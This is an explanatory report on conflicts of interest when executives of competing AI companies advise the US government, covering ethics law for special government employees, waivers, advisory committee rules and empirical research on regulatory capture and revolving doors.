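# Conflicts of interest when executives of rival AI companies advise governments

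## What the conflict is and how to tell whether it matters

Governments take much of their advice on artificial intelligence (AI) policy from people who run AI companies or invest in them. Some hold a government post or a seat on an official council. Others have no official title but can speak directly to a president or minister. Their companies compete for the same customers, engineers and public contracts, so advice about a rule can affect both the adviser's own firm and its competitors.

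In March 2026 President Donald Trump named the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a body of outsiders that advises the White House. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Lisa Su of its competitor AMD and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Microsoft's executives were not named (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*), nor was Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

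Musk and Amodei reached the president anyway. In May Musk telephoned Trump to argue against an executive order on testing AI models, according to press accounts collected in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). On 27 September Amodei had dinner with Trump, their first one-on-one meeting, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026). *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) names both men among 31 confirmed guests at a lunch two days later, to which OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Zuckerberg sits on the council, and Kahn also lists him among the May callers. Ethics law treats a council member and a dinner guest very differently, although both may be talking to the president about the same rule.

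### Having a conflict and acting on it

A conflict of interest is a situation in which an official's or adviser's private interest could influence a public duty, whether or not it does. A trade official who owns shares in a chipmaker has a conflict as soon as she starts drafting chip rules, even if every rule she drafts is sound. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, a common reference for its mostly wealthy member countries, define the conflict in terms of private interests that "could improperly influence" an official's work. If the interest has improperly influenced a decision, the OECD calls it misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

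American medicine takes much the same view. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk, and treats finding one as a judgement about the situation, not the person. The OECD, however, keeps a separate category of "apparent" conflict for an interest that looks as if it could sway an official but could not. The National Academies object that contrasting actual with perceived conflicts invites people to say that no conflict exists until somebody has acted on it. The objection seems right for an executive with a large stake in the affected company, because the stake is real even if its effect is in doubt.

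The National Academies also explain why ethics policies do not try to judge motives. Outsiders can rarely establish them, a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow, and research suggests that an interest can influence people without their noticing. Advisers often reply that critics should judge the decision, not the adviser's shares. This is more useful after the decision, when there are drafts, dates and final texts to compare. While officials are still making a rule, most of the people it affects cannot assess it, and those who can may be too late to prevent the damage. Even a good decision may not be accepted if it came from people with money at stake.

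Besides shares, the OECD counts family ties, affiliations and any future job an official is negotiating for as private interests. Future jobs are one concern about the revolving door, the movement of people in either direction between government posts and the firms those posts affect. An engineer who leaves an AI company to write testing standards brings knowledge that the government lacks, but if she hopes to go back, she also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Few countries track where ministers and senior officials go after they leave, and the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) links weak rules on such moves to undue influence and regulatory capture.

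Regulatory capture is a lasting state in which policy serves the regulated industry, or one firm in it, at the public's expense. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the usual scholarly definition, by Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Their definition requires the industry to divert regulation "consistently or repeatedly", and by its own intent and action, so one favour to one firm does not qualify. Capture does not require conflicted staff, since officials who own no shares can defer to an industry for decades. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket that the "public interest" is hard to define, and suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed. This method is less useful for a voluntary scheme that is not based on a statute.

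Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president to leave the federal railroad commission in place because he expected it to adopt the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one man with a possible interest in the matter made a prediction.

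The remaining distinction is between formal and informal advisers. A formal adviser holds an appointment, and the kind of appointment determines how many ethics rules apply. An informal adviser has access but no appointment. The Department of Justice's *Conflict of Interest* (1977) considered the status of an unnamed "Mr. A", who spoke to President Jimmy Carter by telephone almost every day. The department concluded that the calls alone did not make Mr. A a government employee. But he had also begun to chair meetings of agency staff and coordinate the administration's work on one social issue, and the department concluded that he needed a formal designation for that work.

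A caller like Mr. A has no official duty that his private interests could corrupt. The danger is that the president, who does have an official duty, will mistake a competitor's self-interested arguments for neutral advice.

### What rivalry adds

The standard example of a conflict of interest involves one official with one interest. When the heads of competing companies advise a president, there are several interests, which may align or clash. Suppose the heads of two invented companies, Alder and Birch, advise the same president. Alder keeps its AI model on its own servers and sells access to it. Birch lets anyone download its model and makes its money from cloud computing.

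Suppose the president is considering requiring a 60-day safety test before any new AI model goes on sale. Each company would lose two months of revenue, and both advisers recommend against the test. Their rivalry doesn't help the public here, and it may even do harm, because the president may mistake the competitors' agreement for independent confirmation.

Suppose instead that the president has decided to regulate and asks where to start. Alder's head proposes a licence for anyone who releases a downloadable model, because criminals could misuse one. Birch's head wants outside inspectors to examine models that companies keep on their own servers, because nobody outside those companies can see how the models work. Either executive may be trying to raise rivals' costs, which means seeking a rule because it burdens competitors more than their own company. But both dangers could be real, so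 the president can't tell from the proposals alone whether either executive is sincere.

An adviser can also gain without any rule changing. Birch's head attends a briefing and learns that the defence ministry will soon buy only models that run without an internet connection. Birch starts building one the next morning. Alder finds out from a public notice six weeks later and loses the contract. A briefing could also reveal the government's test results for a model that Alder has not yet released. Under the OECD's guidelines, officials should not exploit such inside information, and among competitors it is easy to see whom a breach harms.

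Rivals who advise a government together may also check one another. Alder's head says that the proposed safety test would take six months. Birch's head replies that Birch's engineers ran a similar test in nine days. A president advised only by Alder's head would have believed the six-month estimate. But Birch will correct Alder only if doing so doesn't hurt Birch, so the check is weakest on questions where the whole industry wants the same answer. The check also fails if Birch has no seat on the council, which is one reason it matters who was missing in March.

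Competitors disagreed over the voluntary testing order in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured it, Kahn reports, while Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Support for a rule deserves as much scrutiny as opposition. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that the developers of leading frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) already submitted them to government testers voluntarily. An order that built on this practice might have required little extra from those companies, though there is no evidence that they backed it for that reason.

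A chief executive who attended the September lunch said that Amodei raised concerns about AI safety there. According to *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump then told reporters that the executives had agreed that companies should police themselves. So the presence of a dissenting competitor had no visible effect on the president's summary.

### Why governments ask them anyway

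Governments have strong reasons to listen to AI executives. A handful of companies train the frontier models and are the first to learn what the models can do. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model out of concern that its cybersecurity skill would help hackers attack critical infrastructure. Officials could hardly have made policy on such a model without talking to the company that had it. The government has its own testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Kahn notes that they do not necessarily have access to classified information or the advanced cybersecurity expertise that parts of the national security establishment have. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubt that the center could keep up with a 90-day review of every model, given that companies had recently released six in three months.

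A government cannot easily require experts to give up their companies before advising it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President* (2018), the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which interprets the ethics rules for the executive branch, believes the government would not get the expertise it needs if temporary advisers had to abandon their private careers. The OECD also warns that rules can be strict enough to deter people from public office.

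This argument supports asking companies how their models behave more than it supports asking a chief executive whether there should be a rule. The engineers and researchers who work on a model usually know it best, but most of the 13 original council members were executives or investors. Goldman counts one academic researcher, the physicist John Martinis. Governments can also build their own knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 and, by Kahn's account, found it almost as capable as Mythos. Officials' reliance on the companies depends partly on what governments have been willing to pay for.

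### Four questions for each case

A conflict of interest shows that influence was possible, but not that it happened. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son quarrel bitterly with his father a few days before the father was killed, the police have a suspect, but the quarrel alone is not enough to convict him. Four questions help to move from suspicion to evidence. The testing order of May 2026, which Trump postponed about three hours before the signing ceremony, is a first illustration of how they work.

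1. What access did the role give that an ordinary lobbyist lacks? Any company can write to officials and ask for a meeting. An adviser may see drafts early, attend internal briefings or reach the president when a decision is hours away. In May the leading AI companies had all received briefings on the order, so knowing its contents set nobody apart. A line to the president on the day of the ceremony did.

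2. What private interest did the policy affect? The answer should name a holding, a company or a prospective job, and give a direction: would the rule have cost the adviser's firm money, and would it have cost competitors more? A belief is not a private interest. David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who also telephoned Trump that day, holds that federal regulation will slow American innovation, as do plenty of people with no money in AI. Where someone's convictions and investments point the same way, it is possible to establish the stake without learning which of the two moved him.

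3. Did policy change? This takes a comparison of texts, and some patience. On 21 May the order looked dead, and on 2 June the White House released a version of it. The hardest change to detect is the rule that officials never propose because they expect a powerful adviser to object. It leaves no draft behind.

4. What else could explain the change? One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", Frazier and Rozenshtein note, and Trump himself spoke of keeping the lead over China. A 90-day review would have imposed a real delay on companies that took part. According to Axios, it was also unclear whether those companies could still share a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. Carpenter and Moss fault the economist W. Kip Viscusi for skipping this step. Viscusi saw that large firms no longer sought changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust, and presumed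 that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or plain public support could each have kept the standard in place.

Timing and wording are usually the best evidence for telling the explanations apart. If officials struck out a clause on Monday, an adviser's call on Tuesday explains very little about that decision. If the final text contains an exemption that only the adviser's company had asked for, and that fits only its product, the private interest becomes the most likely explanation. A finding of capture would still need a series of such episodes.

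## US ethics rules for temporary officials and outside advisers

Under US law, an adviser's duties depend on her appointment, not on how much influence she has. Full-time officials must follow all the conflict-of-interest rules, temporary officials follow a less strict set, and informal advisers with no appointment follow almost none. Executives who want to keep their companies while they serve usually do so as special government employees (SGEs), if they take an appointment at all.

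### Temporary officials and the 130 days

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a special government employee (SGE) is someone the government takes on, with or without pay, to perform temporary duties for at most 130 days in any 365-day period, or about half a working year. The days can be consecutive or spread over many months.

Congress created the category of "special government employee" in 1962. Older conflict-of-interest statutes, some from the nineteenth century, made little allowance for part-time service. A physicist who advised an agency ten days a year could break the law by helping her own university with a claim against the government, and agencies had trouble recruiting such people. The 1962 act kept the core ban on self-interested decisions for everyone but relaxed most of the other restrictions for temporary staff.

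Under OGE's guidance, an agency appointing someone estimates how many days she will serve in the next 365. Any day on which she does government work counts as a full day, even a Sunday with two hours of calls, although agencies may ignore trivial tasks such as filling in personnel forms. If the agency made its estimate in good faith, she remains an SGE until the 365 days end, even if she works more days than expected, and the agency doesn't have to reconsider her status until then. So the limit applies more to the agency's estimate than to the days she actually works. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because agencies don't routinely publish the count.

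### The elements of section 208

Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, applies to SGEs from their first day. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it an offence for an official to take part, personally and substantially, in a particular matter in which she knows that she, or someone closely tied to her, has a financial interest. Prosecutors do not have to prove that she made money or slanted her advice. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation. Cases are rare. TRAC, a research group that follows federal enforcement, had counted two prosecutions in fiscal 2026 by August. It reproduces the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) beside its figures.

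OGE's *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, explains the statute's terms with dozens of hypothetical cases. An official takes part "personally" if she does the work or actively supervises a subordinate who does it. She takes part "substantially" if her involvement is significant, even if it doesn't decide the outcome. Giving advice can be enough, even if someone else signs the decision. In OGE's example of insubstantial involvement, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of shares in a company under investigation may tell the investigators how many staff they can hire.

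The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. An effect is direct if it has a close causal link to the decision and doesn't depend on speculative events, and predictable if there is a real possibility that it will occur. The size of the effect is irrelevant. In one of OGE's cases, a university researcher joins a committee reviewing a heart device. The manufacturer also has a contract with her university to develop a kidney device. She may take part because nothing suggests that the heart review will affect the kidney contract. She would have a conflict if the committee were reviewing the kidney device, because under the contract the university must do any extra testing that the committee's questions make necessary.

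An official must treat the interests of certain people and organisations as her own: her spouse, minor children and general business partners; any organisation she serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee; and anyone with whom she is negotiating about a job. An executive who keeps her company position while serving in government must therefore treat all of the company's interests as her own, even if she owns no shares. The rule does not cover the interests of adult children, friends, or former employers with whom she has no remaining financial tie.

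A separate impartiality rule from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) can fill some of these gaps. It applies when a reasonable person would question an official's fairness, such as in a case involving a recent employer. OGE's *"Personal and Substantial" as Modifier of "Participation"* (1998) notes that an employee may have to stay out of a matter completely, even where her part in it would not be substantial. But the impartiality rule is administrative, not criminal, and an agency can authorise her to take part anyway.

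An official with a disqualifying interest can either sell it and then act on the matter, or recuse herself, which means not taking part. She does not have to put the recusal in writing unless an ethics agreement, an ethics official or a superior requires it. As a result, a journalist may later find no record of whether an adviser stayed out of a decision.

### Contracts, industry rules and broad policy

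Whether section 208 applies often turns on the phrase "particular matter". OGE divides government business by how narrowly it focuses on somebody's interests.

Section 208 covers two kinds of particular matter. The first involves specific parties, as in a contract, licence application, lawsuit or investigation. The second, which OGE calls a particular matter of general applicability, has no named parties but focuses on a discrete and identifiable class. An example is a regulation that applies only to companies operating meat-packing plants. Section 208 does not cover broad policy directed at a large and diverse group, such as workplace safety rules for every employer in the United States or the Council of Economic Advisers' recommendations on growth.

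A policy can become a particular matter as it gets more specific. In OGE's view, a proposal for broad health care reform is not a particular matter, but considering and implementing the section that limits drug prices is. Similarly, the general American response to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, but a discussion of whether to seize a particular oil field is. An official with a conflict may therefore join the early discussion of principles and have to leave when the details come up. By then she may have had considerable influence over which details her colleagues consider.

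AI policy is hard to classify under this scheme. A policy on AI looks broad because almost every employer, school and agency may use the technology, but the few companies that develop frontier models may gain or lose far more than anyone else. OGE's test depends on whom the policy is directed to, so a concentrated effect on a few companies does not by itself make a broad policy particular.

### Small holdings and employment

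OGE exempts interests that it considers too remote or too small to affect an official's work. For publicly traded shares, the limits apply to the combined holdings of the official, her spouse and her minor children:

- In a matter with specific parties, they may hold up to $15,000 in the affected companies.
- If their shares are in companies that are not parties but that the matter would still affect, the limit is $25,000 across all affected companies.
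- In a matter of general applicability, they may hold up to $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together.

In *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002), the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 and added the exemption for non-parties. OGE lists no change to any of these limits among its rulemakings from February 2023 to March 2026.

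In one of OGE's examples, a Commerce Department employee may help draft export rules for portable computers even though she owns $17,000 of shares in one manufacturer and $20,000 in another. The limit is lower for an official who monitors a company's contract. If his shares in the company rise from under $15,000 to $17,500, he must stop working on the contract, sell the excess or obtain a waiver. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value. Shares in a private company have no exempt amount under these rules, so $500 of stock in a private AI start-up can disqualify an official when $15,000 of Nvidia stock would not.

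Another exemption lets an SGE on an advisory committee take part in a matter of general applicability that affects her outside employer, provided the matter has no special or distinct effect on her or the employer beyond its effect on the class. In OGE's example, a chemist at a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials because the standards will affect all developers alike.

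The exemption covers her job but not her shares. OGE contrasts the chemist with an engineer at a defence contractor who joins a committee on laser-guided missiles and owns $20,000 of his employer's stock. He needs a waiver unless his holding falls within one of the dollar limits. Shares can make up much of a senior employee's pay at AI companies, so the employment exemption alone will probably help few of the people a president is likely to invite.

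### Two kinds of waiver

An official with a larger interest can seek a waiver in advance. Section 208(b)(1) allows this for every official, provided the person responsible for her appointment concludes in writing that her stake is too small to be likely to compromise her work for the government. Under OGE's regulation, that person can consider the value of the holding, its size compared with her other assets, her role and the sensitivity of the matter, but cannot rely on her good character.

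That comparison favours the very rich. A $10 million stake might be most of one adviser's savings and a thousandth of another's, so the second adviser has a better case for a waiver to work on the same contract. This is reasonable if people care about money in proportion to what they already have. The reasoning is weaker for a founder, who may want her company to beat its competitors regardless of the effect on her own wealth.

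Section 208(b)(3) applies only to SGEs who serve on advisory committees or are being considered for one. Even if the conflict is serious, the appointing official can certify that the need for the person's services outweighs it. The official may consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find a comparable expert without the conflict. In an industry with a handful of leading developers, both factors could favor almost any well-known executive.

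Under both provisions, the person who grants the waiver is usually the one who wanted the adviser. The president has delegated to the White House Counsel the power to grant waivers to much of the White House staff and to members of presidential committees. The Counsel's office issued David Sacks's waivers. Officials must consult OGE when practicable, but they do not need its consent. Agencies release waivers to the public on request but may withhold parts of them.

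### Where temporary officials have more freedom

Section 208 treats SGEs and regular officials much alike, apart from the provisions for advisory committees. The larger differences are in the surrounding rules.

| Rule | Regular official | SGE |
|---|---|---|
| Outside pay for government work (section 209) | Prohibited, unless the official serves without government pay | Allowed |
| Representing others before the government (sections 203 and 205) | Prohibited in most matters that concern the United States | Prohibited only in certain matters with specific parties |
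| Financial disclosure | Public for senior positions | Usually confidential |
| Tax deferral when selling to remove a conflict | Available with an OGE certificate | Unavailable |

A company can thus pay an SGE her full salary while she serves, including for the hours she spends on government work. Section 209 is meant to stop private parties from paying officials for their public duties, but Congress exempted SGEs, who were not expected to leave their private jobs.

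Section 203 restricts paid representation of others before the government. Under section 203(c), as published on GovInfo, a special government employee (SGE) may not accept pay for representing others in a matter with specific parties if she worked on it as an official. The same applies if the matter is pending in her own department and she has served there for more than 60 days in the past 365. The restriction in *18 U.S.C. Section 205* (2025) is nearly identical but also covers unpaid representation.

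These two statutes allow an executive who has spent 45 days advising the Commerce Department to return there and argue for her company's export licence, provided that she had no substantial part in the licence as an official. They also allow her to lobby on an industry-wide rule, even one she helped draft, because such a rule has no specific parties.

Senior regular officials file a financial report, Form 278e, that anyone can request. Most SGEs file the confidential Form 450, which goes to their agency's ethics officials. An SGE must file publicly only if the position is senior enough, which generally depends on its rate of pay, and the service lasts more than 60 days in a calendar year. An unpaid adviser can have a great deal of influence and still file confidentially. The public may then know that she has a stake in a company but not how large the stake is.

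SGEs are worse off than regular officials only on tax relief. Under subpart J of the ethics disclosure rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), OGE can issue a certificate of divestiture to a regular official who must sell an asset to remove a conflict. If she obtains the certificate before the sale and reinvests the proceeds in permitted property, such as government bonds or diversified funds, she can defer the capital gains tax. Federal tax law excludes SGEs from this relief. A founder serving as an SGE who sold $10 million of shares that cost her almost nothing would owe about $2 million at the top federal rate of 20 percent on long-term gains, before any other taxes. That gives her a strong reason to ask for a waiver instead of selling, especially for a post that may last a few months.

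### Advisory committees and industry representatives

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs groups with outside members that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice. Each committee needs a charter, a fair balance of viewpoints among its members, and a federal official who attends its meetings. It must announce those meetings and normally hold them in public, and the public can generally inspect its papers. Courts have disagreed about whether anyone can sue over a lack of balance. Subcommittees that report only to the main committee can usually meet in private, so they may do most of the work before the committee meets in public.

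The act regulates groups, so it does not apply to a single adviser or to a gathering where each guest gives the president an individual opinion. The September lunch at the White House would probably fall outside it, unless the guests were there to advise as a group.

An expert whom the government appoints for her own judgement is normally an SGE. But a committee can also include representatives, who speak for an outside group such as chipmakers or trade unions. Representatives are not government employees, so section 208 and the rules on pay and disclosure do not apply to them. The justification is that the other members know whose case they are making. This is more convincing for a trade association's delegate than for the head of one company whose competitors have no seat, because that person may be the only one who can tell the committee what "the industry" thinks. In 2004 the Government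 Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, also found that some agencies had appointed people as representatives when they wanted them as experts, and so had not reviewed their conflicts.

As a compromise, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appoints non-voting industry members to its medical panels as SGEs, with their own exemption from section 208. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, such a member may join a panel's discussion of a company's artificial lens even though she works for, and owns shares in, the maker of a competing lens. A consumer representative on the same panel who owned $30,000 of shares in the manufacturer of the lens under discussion would need a waiver.

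### Advisers without an appointment

Section 208 applies to officers and employees. To be an employee, a person generally needs an appointment, a federal function to perform and a federal official who supervises the work. The calls of President Carter's "Mr. A" did not make him an employee under that test, so someone who only telephones the president does not have to file a financial report, obtain a waiver or recuse.

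Section 208 also doesn't cover the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges, because the U.S. Code excludes them from the definitions of "officer" and "employee" for that section. When the head of an AI company calls the president about a rule, the statute doesn't apply to either of them.

Other laws still prohibit an informal adviser from bribing an official or trading shares on secret government information. Lobbying law requires disclosure from companies that employ lobbyists, but an employee usually counts as a lobbyist only if she spends at least 20 percent of her working time for the company on lobbying. A chief executive who makes a few calls to officials falls well below that threshold.

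### One executive and three requests

Suppose an executive at laboratory A joins a presidential advisory committee as a special government employee (SGE). She owns $10 million of A's publicly traded shares. Within a month, the White House asks her to advise on a contract for rival laboratory B, a safety-testing rule that would cover six developers, and a national AI strategy.

The contract is a matter with specific parties, and A is not one of them. But if A sells similar models to the government, a contract for B will probably reduce A's sales. In OGE's closest example, an FDA committee is reviewing a new lung cancer drug, and one of its members owns $20,000 of shares in the maker of the only similar drug on the market. The member may take part only because $20,000 is below the $25,000 limit for companies that are not parties. The executive's holding is 400 times that limit, and the employment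 exemption does not apply to contracts, so she must recuse herself unless she gets a waiver. If B were supplying something that A does not make, the effect on A might be too speculative for section 208 to apply, but the impartiality rule could still prevent her from taking part.

Like the regulation for meat-packing plants, the testing rule names no parties but focuses on a small class. If A is one of the six developers, the cost and delay of testing would affect it directly. If the executive's only financial interest in A were the job, the advisory committee exemption might apply, provided the rule did not affect A differently from the other five. Under a similar exemption for university staff, OGE found a distinct effect on a university that was one of only two or three likely to win a grant, although every university could apply. Six is a larger class, but the rule could still affect A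 distinctly if A were the only developer with a model ready for release.

She would need a waiver either way, because her shares exceed the limits for a general matter many times over. Under section 208(b)(1), the White House Counsel would have to find that a $10 million stake was unlikely to affect her integrity. Section 208(b)(3) would be easier to satisfy, because the Counsel could acknowledge the conflict and certify that the committee's need for her outweighed it. A safety engineer at A who owned no shares might know more about testing, and could advise on the rule as an SGE member without a waiver as long as the rule had no distinct effect on A.

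The national strategy is probably broad policy, like the economic advisers' recommendations on growth, so she may advise on it without a waiver, no matter how many shares she owns. If a chapter on licences for frontier developers is added to the draft, she should stay out of the discussion of it. She could still argue that agencies everywhere should adopt AI faster, even though faster adoption might be worth more to A than the contract it lost to B.

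She could also turn down the committee seat and advise the president by phone instead. Section 208 would then not apply to her advice on any of the three, including the contract for B.

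## What research on revolving doors and capture has found

Ethics law treats a financial tie as a risk whether or not it changes a decision. For about fifty years, economists, political scientists and medical researchers have tried to measure how often such ties change decisions, mostly in older industries such as trucking, drugs and finance. Research on AI policy is much newer and consists mainly of interviews and counts of documents.

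### Stigler's theory and the demand for proof

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but most later work on capture starts from his article.

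Stigler argued that an industry with political power has reason to seek rules rather than money, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with the firms already in the market. He therefore expected that every industry strong enough to use the state would try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also want subsidies, help with fixing prices, and restrictions on substitutes, as when butter producers want to suppress margarine. The licence that Alder's head proposed for downloadable models would be a restriction on a substitute.

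Stigler tested the theory using the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had set by the early 1930s. Trucks were then taking freight from the railroads, especially on short hauls, so if the railroads had shaped the limits, the strictest ones should appear where rail hauls were short. Stigler compared the 48 states and found that limits were looser where rail hauls were longer, where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana provided more direct evidence. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

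The comparison fits the theory without showing who asked for the limits in the other states. Stigler was content to work backwards from results, and wrote that a policy's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss reject this. Almost any rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Before anyone diagnoses capture, they want three things:

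- a definition of the public interest in the case that evidence could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but they have doubts about the third part. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they write that there is no evidence broadcasters used improper influence to get the Federal Radio Commission to refuse to widen the broadcasting band in 1927, another supposed classic case of capture. The refusal spared existing stations new competition, but listeners and radio manufacturers supported it too, so broadcasters had little need for improper influence.

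Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak from strong capture. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost $40 million to follow. The industry wins exemptions, and the rule now prevents only $70 million of harm at the same cost. The public still gains $30 million, so capture is weak and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If the exemptions had cut the benefit to $30 million, capture would be strong, because the public would be better off without the rule. The two scholars suspect that strong capture is rare.

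A standard that requires proof of intent will miss some real capture, as its proponents concede. It will probably miss more where companies influence regulators by telephone, because calls leave fewer records than letters. The standard is also hard to apply to what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook so thoroughly that they advance its agenda believing they are serving the public.

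### What connections are worth

Studies of the revolving door can reduce guesswork about motives by looking at what happens when a connection begins or ends. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent on average, or roughly $182,000 a year. The lobbyist's knowledge of policy presumably didn't change when the senator left, so clients seem to have been paying for access. Revenue figures can't show whether that access ever won them a better law.

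Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied officials' decisions directly in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). They found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. Later inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. This is about as close as the research comes to showing that the prospect of a job changes an official's decisions.

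Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, points the other way. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases over misleading accounts. Lawyers hoping for private jobs might go easy on the other side to make friends, or fight hard to show their skill. On the whole, the evidence favoured the idea that they fight hard.

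The two results are compatible if officials try to display whatever their next employer values. A firm applying for patents likes a generous examiner, while a law firm wants somebody who wins. AI companies could hire for either reason. A government tester whose reputation rests on finding dangerous flaws in models has good reason to be thorough, even if she hopes to work for a developer. The incentive is worse for an official whom companies would hire mainly for her access to former colleagues.

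The closest research on executives who visit presidents is *All the President's Friends* (2020) by Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang. They matched White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 with share prices, and found that companies' shares tended to outperform after their executives met important policymakers. The companies also seemed to win more government contracts and some regulatory relief. Because executives may seek meetings when business is already going well, Brown and Huang also used the surprise result of the 2016 election, after which companies with access to the Obama administration did worse than similar companies without it. This is better evidence that access has value, although companies close to Obama may also have had more to lose from Trump's policies. Visitor records would not include the telephone calls of May 2026.

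### Votes on FDA advisory committees

Unlike these studies, research on drug approval separates advisers tied to one company from advisers tied to several competitors. The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, and many of the experts have consulted for drug companies or own shares in them. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It estimated how each kind of tie affected the odds that a member would side with the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review.

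| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, compared with members who had no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times | 0.03 |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 0.005 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the tie made no difference, and researchers usually take values below 0.05 seriously. If a member with no ties is equally likely to vote either way, odds of 1.49 raise the chance of a vote for the sponsor to about 60 percent. For members of the sponsor's own advisory board, that chance is 83 percent. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, later put the overall effect of a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points, according to the trade journal AJMC.

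Pham-Kanter's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that members who owned shares only in a drug's sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, tended to vote more favourably. Members who took speaking fees or similar honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties. The study detected no bias among members tied only to competitors.

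Ties to several competing firms might cancel out, because a consultant to three of them gains little when one wins. She may also know the competing drugs better, or be eminent enough not to depend on any one client. The votes don't show which explanation is right.

The data also don't prove that the money changed anybody's mind. A company choosing advisers will naturally pick doctors who already think well of its drug, which could explain much of the result for advisory boards. The data show a pro-sponsor tendency among members tied only to the sponsor and no clear tendency among members with several ties, but they don't establish that the two groups differ. Calculated from the published figures, the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 is only about one standard error, which chance could easily produce.

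Two earlier studies, one of which the FDA commissioned, found no significant link between ties and votes, perhaps because they had less data. A review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), calls the evidence on voting members mixed. The pattern is much clearer for members of the public who speak at the hearings, where those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Here too, the opinion may have come before the money, since a patient who did well on a drug might both praise it and accept the maker's help. An executive who telephones a president has more in common with these speakers than with committee members, because the speakers are there to make a case and the members have to judge it.

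### What carries over to AI

The drug results apply best when a government is deciding about one company's product, as when it considers a contract for laboratory B. B's chief executive would be like the advisers tied only to a drug's sponsor, but with far more at stake than a consulting fee. The head of laboratory A would be like the advisers tied only to a competitor. Pham-Kanter found no bias in that group, but they were experts with a side income from industry, and it would be rash to expect a founder who has spent years trying to beat B to be as impartial.

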